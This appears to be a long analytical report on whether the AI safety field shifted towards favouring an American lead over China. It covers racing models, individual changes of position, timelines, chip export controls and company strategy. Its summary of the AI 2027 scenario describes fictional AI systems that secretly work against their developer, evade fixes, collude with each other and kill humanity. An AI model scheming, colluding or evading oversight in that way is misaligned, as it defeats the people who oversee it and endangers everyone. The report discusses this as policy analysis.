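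Suppose that without racing there is a 20% chance of misalignment, and that if it is avoided, the authoritarian state wins half the time. With racing, the chance of misalignment rises to 35%, but the authoritarian state wins only 10% of the time otherwise. The expected values are

not racing = 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*)

racing = 0.65 × (0.9 + 0.1*v*)

Racing cuts the overall chance of an authoritarian victory from 40% to 6.5% but raises the chance of misalignment by 15 percentage points. Whether racing is the better choice therefore depends on *v*, the value assigned to an authoritarian victory. Racing scores higher than not racing if *v* is 0.4 (0.61 versus 0.56) and lower if *v* is 0.7 (0.63 versus 0.68). The two are equal when *v* is about 0.55.

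Aschenbrenner, who feared a dictatorship that never ends, would presumably put *v* close to 0, which would make racing better even if it raised the chance of misalignment to 55%. niplav's inputs value a Chinese future at about 84% of an American one. With *v* at 0.84, not racing has a value of 0.74 and racing 0.64. This is the opposite of niplav's own result, because here racing increases the risk of misalignment.

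It is hard to choose *v* impartially. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, whose author is not American but supports the United States in the race, asks whether this preference is "just selfish and downstream of my personal circumstances". Even with a low *v*, small changes elsewhere can reverse the result. At a *v* of 0.4, racing stops being better if it raises the chance of misalignment to a little over 40% instead of 35%, or if the authoritarian state would have won only 39% of the time without a race. Nobody can estimate either number to within five points. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* finds that carefully chosen numbers like these could justify racing if the two sides can't coordinate, but it calls that argument "sloppy" and says that racing on these grounds would be "tremendously regretful".

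The illustration also assumes that racing produces a comfortable win, which it might not. Two more invented cases show how much this matters. In one, the race ends in a near tie, so the authoritarian state wins as often as it would have without racing. In the other, democracies get far ahead and use enough of their lead for safety work to bring the risk of misalignment back down to 20%.

| | Chance of misalignment | Authoritarian win otherwise | Score if *v* = 0.4 | Score if *v* = 0.7 |
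|---|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | 20% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Racing, comfortable win | 35% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Racing, near tie | 35% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Wide lead, partly spent on safety | 20% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The wide lead is best at either value of *v*, and the near tie is worst. So people who disagree strongly about China could agree to seek a lead if they expected it to be wide, and to avoid a race if they expected a near tie. Aschenbrenner and Amodei were arguing for a wide lead. But a government that seeks one can't be sure of the result, because its rival may speed up in response and its own companies may not want to slow down once they are ahead.

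## Who changed position, and who did not?

People who were already well known in the field before 2022 are a better test of whether the field changed its mind, because their earlier statements can be compared with later ones. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's prominent arguments for a wide lead can make it look as if everyone did. In the table, a change is "documented" if someone's dated statements or actions plainly conflict, and "inferred" if the later ones only fit awkwardly with the earlier ones.

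| Person | Earlier position | Later position | Change on racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2014: rivals should collaborate | 2025–26: companies build AGI with investors from all countries; move fast, then pause briefly | Inferred |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2021: undecided, but feared that people would care too much about winning | 2025: works at Anthropic and wants it to stay competitive | Documented in his work, inferred in his views |
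| Carl Shulman | 2013: co-wrote the race model | 2024: opposes voluntary pauses, more open to binding international controls later | None found |
| Helen Toner | 2023: regulation would not hand China the lead | 2025: still doubts that China is racing to AGI | None found |
| Sam Altman | 2023: the government should license powerful AI | 2025: requiring approval would endanger America's lead | Documented |
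| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2000: co-founded an institute to build safe superintelligence | 2023–25: nobody should build it | Documented, towards a halt |
| Max Tegmark | 2017: developers should cooperate on safety | 2023: six-month pause; 2025: prohibition | Documented, towards a halt |

### Bostrom's two later papers

In 2014 Bostrom thought that an international project might eventually build superintelligence. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests leaving the job to companies whose shares people and governments all over the world can buy. In the fullest version, a single company based in the United States sells ordinary shares to anyone, and might reserve shares with many more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. China could invest too, perhaps with a 20% limit on any one country's stake. The US government would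 promise not to seize the company, and the company could place some of its data centres abroad to make that promise more believable. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would stop if too many of them withdrew their consent.

Bostrom hopes that a rival with a stake in the winner would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, and he cites his race model with Armstrong and Shulman. In the model's terms, the stake reduces enmity. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.5. But Bostrom writes that investment is "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals give up their own projects, though it might make those projects a little smaller or less urgent.

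Bostrom's proposal would still let the United States seek a lead. It could keep restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and could help the chosen company get far ahead through subsidies and rules that hold back its competitors. But Bostrom opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. In 2014 he thought that isolating an international project might keep its secrets safe, but he now doubts that a project with staff from so many countries could keep them.

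Bostrom still thinks people should choose genuine worldwide cooperation whenever it is available, and he presents shareholding as a fallback. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he added that he was not highly confident in the model. He seems to have changed his mind more about what is achievable than about what would be best.

His next paper looks more like a reversal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model they have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once increases life expectancy when

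(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait for safety research. Whether waiting helps depends on how much safer a year of research makes the launch. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If the risk from AI is 20% and a year of research would cut it to 18%, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5%, so waiting roughly breaks even. If research would cut the risk from 50% to 45%, the relative gain is 10% and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Bostrom's fuller models usually favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system to test.

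Mindplex, an online magazine, described the change in Bostrom's position as "a striking evolution in his thinking" (*Bostrom on AI development*, 2026). But much of the difference arises because Bostrom asked a different question in his 2026 paper than in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence* ended by treating the reduction of existential risk as humanity's principal moral priority, at least from a point of view that also counts people who don't exist yet. Bostrom still notes in the 2026 paper that even very long delays in AI development can be best from that point of view if they lower the risk. When readers objected to the paper, he replied that he would not argue that the narrower view, which counts only existing people, is correct, or that he would endorse it "all-things-considered".

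On racing, the paper is closer to Aschenbrenner's position than the 2014 book was. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and give up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that the gap is only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were about to arrive, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. He expresses no preference about which country should be in front, whereas that preference was central to Aschenbrenner's case.

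### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and so helped decide which AI safety work got money. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), he contrasted two ways of thinking about advanced AI. People focused on caution want to avoid haste and get rivals to cooperate, while people focused on competition care most about which government or company develops it first.

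He took both seriously and said he was unsure which mattered more. But he feared that most people would drift towards competition for poor reasons, because helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone, people are too confident about who the good guys are, and speeding up AI can be lucrative. He considered misaligned AI the worst outcome, followed by a scramble in which countries with advanced technology tried to outpace or attack one another. The actions he thought a cautious person might favour included resisting hawkish foreign policy and discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI.

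Karnofsky also mentioned, in parentheses, that someone who cared mainly about caution might want to hurry now so that one country could get far enough ahead to take its time later. He neither endorsed nor rejected this argument, which is the main safety argument for a democratic lead and appeared three years before Amodei's essay.

Holden Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said Anthropic should care a lot about winning the race and staying at the frontier. In 2021 he had given "supporting and trying to speed up AI labs" run by wise people as an example of the competitive approach, so by his own definition he had moved towards it.

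Karnofsky rejected the idea that companies are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma in which each would slow down if the others did. He thought too many of them either didn't believe in the risks or didn't mind them. He expected that if Anthropic stopped, its competitors would celebrate and hire more of the people who want to win. He guessed that even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly.

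If he is right, a careful company does little for safety by quitting. His argument also gives less reason to hope that a company with a comfortable lead will be careful, because a company that doesn't believe in the danger would have no reason to use its lead for safety.

Karnofsky still said he would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal, and that the only way to be really safe would be to "get out of a race dynamic" by making everyone follow the same rules. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. The best evidence that his views changed is how firmly he now dismisses a coordination problem he once treated as a serious possibility. His reasoning was about companies, so it is weak evidence of whether he thinks the United States should race China.

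He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president. 80,000 Hours noted in its introduction to the interview that he could not seem independent no matter where he worked. This is a reason to check his argument, which rests mostly on his impressions of other companies, but not to dismiss it.

### Shulman, Toner and Altman

The researcher Carl Shulman seems not to have changed his position. In a 2024 interview with Wiblin, he opposed AI companies voluntarily pausing their research, but he saw a stronger case for binding international controls once the most dangerous period was close. This fits his 2013 paper with Armstrong and Bostrom, which models a dangerous race in which a team that becomes more careful on its own mostly helps less careful teams win.

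Toner has been consistent too. In June 2023 she and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington was overestimating Chinese AI and that regulation would not make America lose its lead. In 2025 she similarly doubted that China's leaders expected AGI soon. She supports controls on chipmaking equipment, but by her account these were part of the original CSET case. She has supported an important part of the lead strategy for years without accepting that a race to AGI is under way.

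Altman changed his position, though more on regulation than on racing. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. In a July 2024 article in *The Washington Post*, he presented a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. OpenAI has also dropped its promise to help a careful rival that was about to reach AGI.

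Altman's argument for racing predates OpenAI. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later came out in a lawsuit between them, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By 2024 he was making much the same argument with authoritarian governments in place of Google, though his view of regulation had changed.

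### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to The Guardian (2023). No company paused. Tegmark, who organised the letter, told the newspaper he had not expected them to, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Musk announced his own AI company that July, which suggests that signing the letter committed people to little.

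Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. His early position was very different. MIRI originally aimed to build a safe superintelligence itself, and in *A guide to the AI tribes* Justen remarks on the irony that the man who did most to warn the world about extinction from AI also helped to launch Google DeepMind.

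By 2025 the demands had grown. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposed an indefinite treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

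These documents differ widely in what they would require of China. The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence don't mention it. The letter called for a pause by "all key actors", which would include Chinese companies, but did not explain how to persuade them. Yudkowsky's proposal would bind China like every other country, by force if necessary. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 is the most specific. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, bans research leading towards superintelligence and tracks AI chips so that each side can check on the other. Both countries would have to accept inspection, and neither would end up ahead. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for this did not exist.

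One LessWrong commenter, who leaned towards racing safely, thought that Yudkowsky had ignored politics altogether. The commenter would have taken him more seriously if he had proposed something like the New START nuclear weapons treaty or the 2015 Iran deal. MIRI's draft supplies much of the missing detail about verification but explains less about why two hostile governments would sign.

### Tegmark's two camps

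Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the field had "increasingly split" in recent years into those who would race safely and those who would not race. He thought those willing to race tend to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while those opposed tend to want binding standards like the ones for medicines, with no superintelligence until it can meet them.

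Three people in the table fit this easily. Yudkowsky and Tegmark don't want a race, and Altman wants to win one and has come to oppose the strictest rules. Karnofsky doesn't fit, because he wants Anthropic to compete but also thinks that only government rules that apply to everyone could make AI really safe. Shulman opposes voluntary pauses but is open to international controls. Bostrom wants to reach AGI quickly, at least for the sake of people alive today, and then slow down. Toner mainly disputes the claim that there is a race with China.

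The statement Tegmark used to separate the camps is also an imperfect test. An OpenAI employee who read his post refused to sign for reasons unrelated to winning a race. The employee thought that nobody had defined superintelligence well enough to ban it, and that a ban would drive companies and countries to develop AI in secret. Another reader answered that the statement need not lead to a law, since biologists had agreed to a voluntary moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments in 1975. Tegmark also mentioned someone at a leading company who agreed with the statement but feared that signing would hurt their career.

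One reader suggested adding a group that supports both safety research and efforts to stop the race, because nobody knows which will work. Another called that group fake and said almost nobody who claims to belong to it really does both. A third distinguished opponents of racing who never want superintelligence from those who only want to wait, though several readers replied that both would recommend the same thing today. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* dismisses the two-camp framing as counterproductive.

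The division reflects a real choice, since a company cannot both stay at the frontier and stop, but it doesn't show when people chose sides. The 2023 statement on extinction did not address racing, so the 2025 statement may have exposed a disagreement that had existed for years.

### What surveys could settle

A survey would be better evidence than a list of famous people. Ideally, it would have asked AI safety researchers the same questions about racing, export controls and a pause in about 2017 and again in 2025. Tegmark bases his account on personal experience and cites no survey, and the surveys that other writers in this debate cite measure different things.

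Karnofsky's 2021 article describes an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, on how likely alignment failures were to drastically reduce the value of the future. Answers were spread from less than 5% to more than 95%. The 2023 survey of 2,778 experts found them divided on whether faster or slower progress in AI would be better, but most were AI researchers in general, not safety specialists, and their preferences about speed don't show their views on China.

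The 2021 answers help explain how the field could divide over racing without many people changing their minds. Views on racing depend heavily on how hard alignment seems, and optimists and pessimists about alignment were already working side by side when nearly everyone who wrote about racing opposed it. They had less need to argue about racing while AGI seemed far off and none of them was close to building it.

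### Changed minds, newcomers and influence

The clearest changes of mind were towards a halt. Yudkowsky gave up on building superintelligence himself, and Tegmark went from asking developers to cooperate to asking for a prohibition. The evidence of movement in the other direction is thinner. Karnofsky moved some way towards competition, Bostrom became more willing to accept speed, and Altman turned against licensing. None of them announced that he had been wrong about races. Some people held both ideas from early on. Carrick Flynn, who wrote the 2020 CSET brief on export controls, had earlier written *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) with Bostrom and Dafoe.

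Newcomers account for some of the rest. Aschenbrenner, the most forceful advocate of an American lead, was still at school when *Superintelligence* came out, so he had no earlier opposition to racing to abandon. In his first work in the field, a 2020 paper on existential risk that Bostrom cites, he argued that faster economic growth could make humanity safer in the long run even if it raised the danger for a while, because rich societies spend more on protecting themselves. Amodei's co-author Matt Pottinger came from the first Trump administration. Nobody knows how many others joined with similar views, and the halt camp gained newcomers as well. Most of the people who signed its petitions were probably never AI safety researchers, so the growth from 30,000 signatures to more than 100,000 shows increased public support rather than a change of views within the field.

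The biggest change was probably in who had influence. In 2014 the best-known people in the field worked at small institutes and wrote books and papers. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were among the most valuable private companies in the world, and their leaders could put their views directly to presidents and Congress. A belief that a few dozen people had held quietly could therefore become the field's most visible position without winning over the majority. However, the choice of evidence partly favors this explanation, because a table of famous people will always make the change look like a matter of who is famous.

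The two people in the table who moved most clearly towards competition, Karnofsky and Altman, both work for companies that are competing. That doesn't prove their jobs changed their views. Months before OpenAI existed, Altman wanted somebody to beat Google, and 80,000 Hours says Karnofsky joined Anthropic partly because there is now so much practical safety work to do.

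## Did shorter timelines and rivalry with China cause the change?

Between 2014 and 2026, AGI came to seem much closer and relations between the United States and China got worse. Both changes affected the whole field, including people who didn't work at AI companies, and either might explain why some who feared a race came to want a lead over China. But shorter timelines (estimates of how soon AGI will arrive) can make people either more or less likely to want such a lead.

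### How one forecast supports two conclusions

Treaties take time because two governments first have to believe in the danger, then agree on terms, and then find a way to check on each other. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the technology for monitoring a rival's data centres would alone take one or two years to get ready. If AGI is two years away, that step could take all the time left. A government can impose export controls much sooner, so someone who expects AGI soon may conclude that policy can now affect only who is ahead. Amodei reasoned this way in his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, where he said that policy should target the years up to 2030.

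Safety research takes time too, and a short timeline leaves less of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need three more years to learn how to keep AGI under control, and that the leading country is one year ahead:

| AGI could arrive in | Safety research still missing by then | Is a one-year lead enough to finish it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | No lead needed |
| 2.5 years | 6 months | Yes |
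| 1 year | 2 years | No |

In the last case, a leader that spent its whole lead on safety would still need another year, and only a halt that also applied to its rival would give researchers enough time. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for a lead up to a point, and beyond that they strengthen the case for a halt. That point depends on how long safety research takes. Aschenbrenner thought a delay of perhaps six months might be enough, whereas Barnett and Scher of MIRI want to prepare for a halt that could last decades.

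Short timelines alone don't explain why some people favoured a lead, because people with similar timelines disagreed about racing. Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI and expected AGI within a few years. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published a forceful argument for an American lead. Ten months later, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a story in which the same kind of race kills almost everyone.

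### The two endings of "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, month by month, how AI might surpass humans. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030. He later explained, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

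In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race. China steals one of its models in February 2027 and concentrates its chips in a single company, DeepCent. But China has only 10% of the world's compute, against 70% for American companies, and it stays about two months behind. By September OpenBrain has a system, Agent-4, that does AI research far faster than people can. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using it, while others warn that a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to pause, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

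In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. China, three months behind and also afraid of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues. Both countries give their AI systems more and more control over weapons and factories. In 2029 they agree to peace and to a shared AI that is supposed to serve both, but the two misaligned systems have actually made the deal with each other. In mid-2030 the shared AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

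In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, but loses its lead as a result. The president then transfers most of the compute of five other American companies to OpenBrain, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. Talks with China fail in December 2027 because neither side trusts the other to comply. OpenBrain's extra compute puts it ahead again within a few months. In July 2028 the two countries sign a treaty that their AIs have negotiated. China's AI is misaligned and secretly betrays its government, while the American one does what it is told. People survive and prosper, though a small committee controls the most powerful AI.

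The race ending of *AI 2027* challenges the case for a lead. Aschenbrenner had argued that a country only two months ahead would keep going out of fear, and OpenBrain does. But it also refuses to stop after the gap has widened and its rival is asking for a truce, because by then it expects to win. So it never uses its lead to improve safety, which Aschenbrenner hoped a leader would do. The slowdown ending supports his argument more, since OpenBrain can delay only because it has so much more compute than DeepCent. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think slowing down is the better choice, but they would not recommend either ending as a plan.

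Both endings of *AI 2027* are fiction, so they show what well-informed people found plausible, not what would happen. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on MIRI's site, praises the forecast but calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". So even readers who share the fear of a race can disagree about whether a brief pause by the leader would be enough.

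### Forecasts and plans in 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its recommendation in July 2026. In *AI 2040*, also called "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the delay would give society more time to prepare. The group knows its timing is awkward, with Congress gridlocked and relations with China tense, but Kokotajlo thought it worth recommending the right thing even to people who probably won't listen.

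Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, says that under the deal the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centres that each side could inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips. Both countries would then let their companies build better AI at the same agreed pace, stop for several years at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

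The plan is also urgent, for reasons unrelated to winning. Arms control agreements tend to lapse. The START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. The group also calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips could gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade.

Alexander finds it plausible that China would agree, because it is behind and an enforced tie would be an improvement. But the United States' lead gives it a reason to refuse. He answers that a frightened American government would want a way to slow down without falling behind, and that the gains from AI would be large enough to satisfy everyone. The scenario doesn't test this answer, because its premise is that America makes only good decisions. Alexander is also not neutral, because he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring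 technology.

The group's timelines had lengthened a little since it published "AI 2027". In July 2025 it moved its median for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half. If superintelligence is four years away, there is time to build a monitoring system that takes one or two. Longer timelines may therefore have made a treaty more attractive to the group, but the evidence for this is weak, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues already preferred slowing down when their timelines were shorter. A better explanation for their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is that he thinks a treaty is unrealistic and they think one is achievable. Kokotajlo also expects alignment to take a long time. According to the summary of an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he believes that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that superintelligence is probably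 only a few years away.

The median forecast in the 2023 survey of experts was 2047. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI even by 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that computers don't care about anything and can't make moral commitments, so people will still have to supply the judgement behind decisions about war. He regards both Aschenbrenner's essays and "AI 2027" as hype that helps AI companies and defence contractors sell their products. If he is right, neither a national lead in AI nor a halt to its development would achieve much.

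By September 2026, that position was already hard to reconcile with events. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. Both companies profit from such talk, and part of the dispute is over definitions. OpenAI means AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Lindsay means a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area. But even within OpenAI, the nearness of AGI was not a simple argument for speed. Jakub Pachocki, one of its leaders, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

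### What R1 showed about chip controls

Rivalry with China is the other possible cause, and the event that did most to make it vivid was DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Whether it discredited the export controls of October 2022 depends on which chips DeepSeek used. Amodei went through them in the ChinaTalk interview, relying on estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had not confirmed:

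- H100. This was the standard chip in the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly had about 10,000. The controls banned their sale to China, so smugglers or a shell company abroad must have supplied them.
- H800. The 2022 rules limited a chip's computing power and communication speed in combination. The H800 had slower communication, which made it legal, and engineers soon found ways to train models around the weakness. The United States closed the loophole in 2023.
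- H20. This chip was still legal. It is unsuitable for training a model from scratch but good for running one. DeepSeek may have used it in the second stage of R1's training, which involves running the model a great deal.

R1 therefore showed that the original US controls did not stop a capable Chinese company from getting close to the best American models. It showed much less about the tighter rules of 2023, because DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s before those rules took effect. It also left open whether Chinese companies could get the millions of chips that Amodei expected AGI to require.

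But R1 didn't show that the controls were working either, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. The shortage may also have led Chinese companies to find ways to need fewer chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that these companies were competing on efficiency, partly because of constraints on their industry. In that case, the controls would have slowed the companies at first but made them harder to slow later.

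People cited R1 in support of policies they already wanted. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, called for stricter export controls, including a ban on the H20. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. Trump revoked the order the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can't have been his reason.

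### Which statements came after which events

If an event changed safety thinkers' minds, the change should come after it. These are the main events and the statements that followed:

| Event | What safety thinkers said next |
|---|---|
| China's national AI plan, 2017 | OpenAI promises to help a careful rival (2018); Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against talk of a race (2018); a CSET brief calls for tighter export controls (2020) |
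| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Amodei argues for stronger export controls (January 2025) |
| Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025 | *AI 2027* (April 2025); Altman opposes government approval of AI models (May 2025) |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (October 2025); MIRI researchers' draft treaty (November 2025) |

American defence contractors and technology executives soon used China's 2017 plan to argue for more money and fewer rules. Transformer also repeats a report in The New Yorker that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Most safety researchers who wrote about the rivalry instead called for cooperation. People close to the field called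 for export controls about three years later, too long a gap to show that the plan caused those calls.

The 2025 events came too late to have caused the argument for a lead. Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei had all made versions of it in 2024, and Amodei and Pottinger published theirs two weeks before R1. R1 did give Amodei a reason to press the case. In the ChinaTalk interview he said he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead, and that this was "just the first time I'm talking about it". That was not quite accurate, because he had described the entente strategy four months earlier. He may well have held the view for a long time, but that claim rests on his own memory.

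Vance's speech and the Action Plan show more about what the new administration wanted than about what safety thinkers believed. In Paris, Vance warned against regulating AI too heavily. According to Axios, he did read "AI 2027", but it came out two months after the speech. The Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and it aims to remove regulatory barriers and spread American technology as widely as possible. The most prominent statements from the field in the following months demanded a halt, but Tegmark and Yudkowsky had been asking for one since 2023.

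The plan may have had more effect in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when it came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, but it suggests how a public commitment to racing could weaken the people in a rival country who would be needed for a treaty.

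Judging by the dates, two slower changes remain possible causes: worsening relations with China since 2017, and the rapid progress in AI that became obvious to the public with ChatGPT in late 2022. Both came before the main arguments for a lead, but they overlapped with each other and with the field's growing influence in Washington, so it isn't possible to tell from their timing how much each one mattered.

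Comparing the Biden administration with Trump's second helps a little to separate the effects of timelines and rivalry. Officials in both wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about how soon AGI would come. Biden's administration, where fear of imminent AGI had spread after ChatGPT, tried to keep AI chips from China. Several senior officials under Trump doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser quoted in Transformer, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". These officials thought winning meant getting the world to use American technology, which was a reason to sell chips. Timelines thus seem to have influenced what kind of lead each government sought. But Trump's AI advisers also had close ties to technology investors, and Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, gave $1 million to his inauguration fund.

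## How far did the AI companies' own strategies drive the change?

Nvidia lobbied to keep selling chips to China. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI models compete with Chinese ones, both argued for an American lead. Business interests may help explain all three companies' positions, but Anthropic's founders also had another reason to find the argument for an American lead convincing. They had joined a race between companies in the hope of making it safer, and much the same reasoning can be applied to countries.

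### Why a careful company would join the race

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and that others will build it regardless, can stay out of the industry or try to be one of its most careful members. Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In an early 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had felt that OpenAI's leaders weren't serious about building the technology in the right way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast is reckless. His middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", was to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something that companies compete on.

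Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, although its name sounds like a plan to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Recruitment is one source of pressure. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

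Anthropic's best evidence that its strategy works is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California and New York later began to require such frameworks by law. This timing is consistent with Anthropic having influenced them, but Anthropic is judging its own influence.

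Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. Amodei believes the delay hurt Anthropic commercially.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to race. He argues that a company can set a good example from second place. Anthropic answers that a careful company that falls behind loses the ability to do safety research. That is a reason to stay near the front, but not to be first.

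### From companies to countries

The company argument and the national one have the same structure:

| Step | A careful company | A democracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI is coming anyway | If we stop, our competitors will carry on | If we stop, China will carry on |
| It matters who builds it | Some companies take less care | An authoritarian state would use it for repression or conquest |
| Being in front brings influence | Others copy our safety practices, and lawmakers listen to us | We can set terms for other countries and afford to slow down |
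| Conclusion | Be among the leaders | Be clearly ahead |

The first step is stronger for one company than for all American companies together. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on with little delay. But American companies build the best models and own most of the compute, so if they all stopped, nobody would advance the frontier until Chinese companies had caught up, and those companies would have no newer American models to copy. Anthropic estimates that the gap is only several months, so an American halt would not prevent advanced AI, but it would delay it by more than any one company could. Amodei's dilemma does not account for this difference. If he had never founded Anthropic, other American companies would have had the leading AI, not authoritarian powers.

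The argument changes when it moves from Anthropic's lead to an American lead. Anthropic controls its own safety practices, but an American lead belongs to every American AI company, including OpenAI, whose leaders Amodei did not trust to build AI properly. Someone can therefore trust Anthropic to be careful without trusting American AI companies in general.

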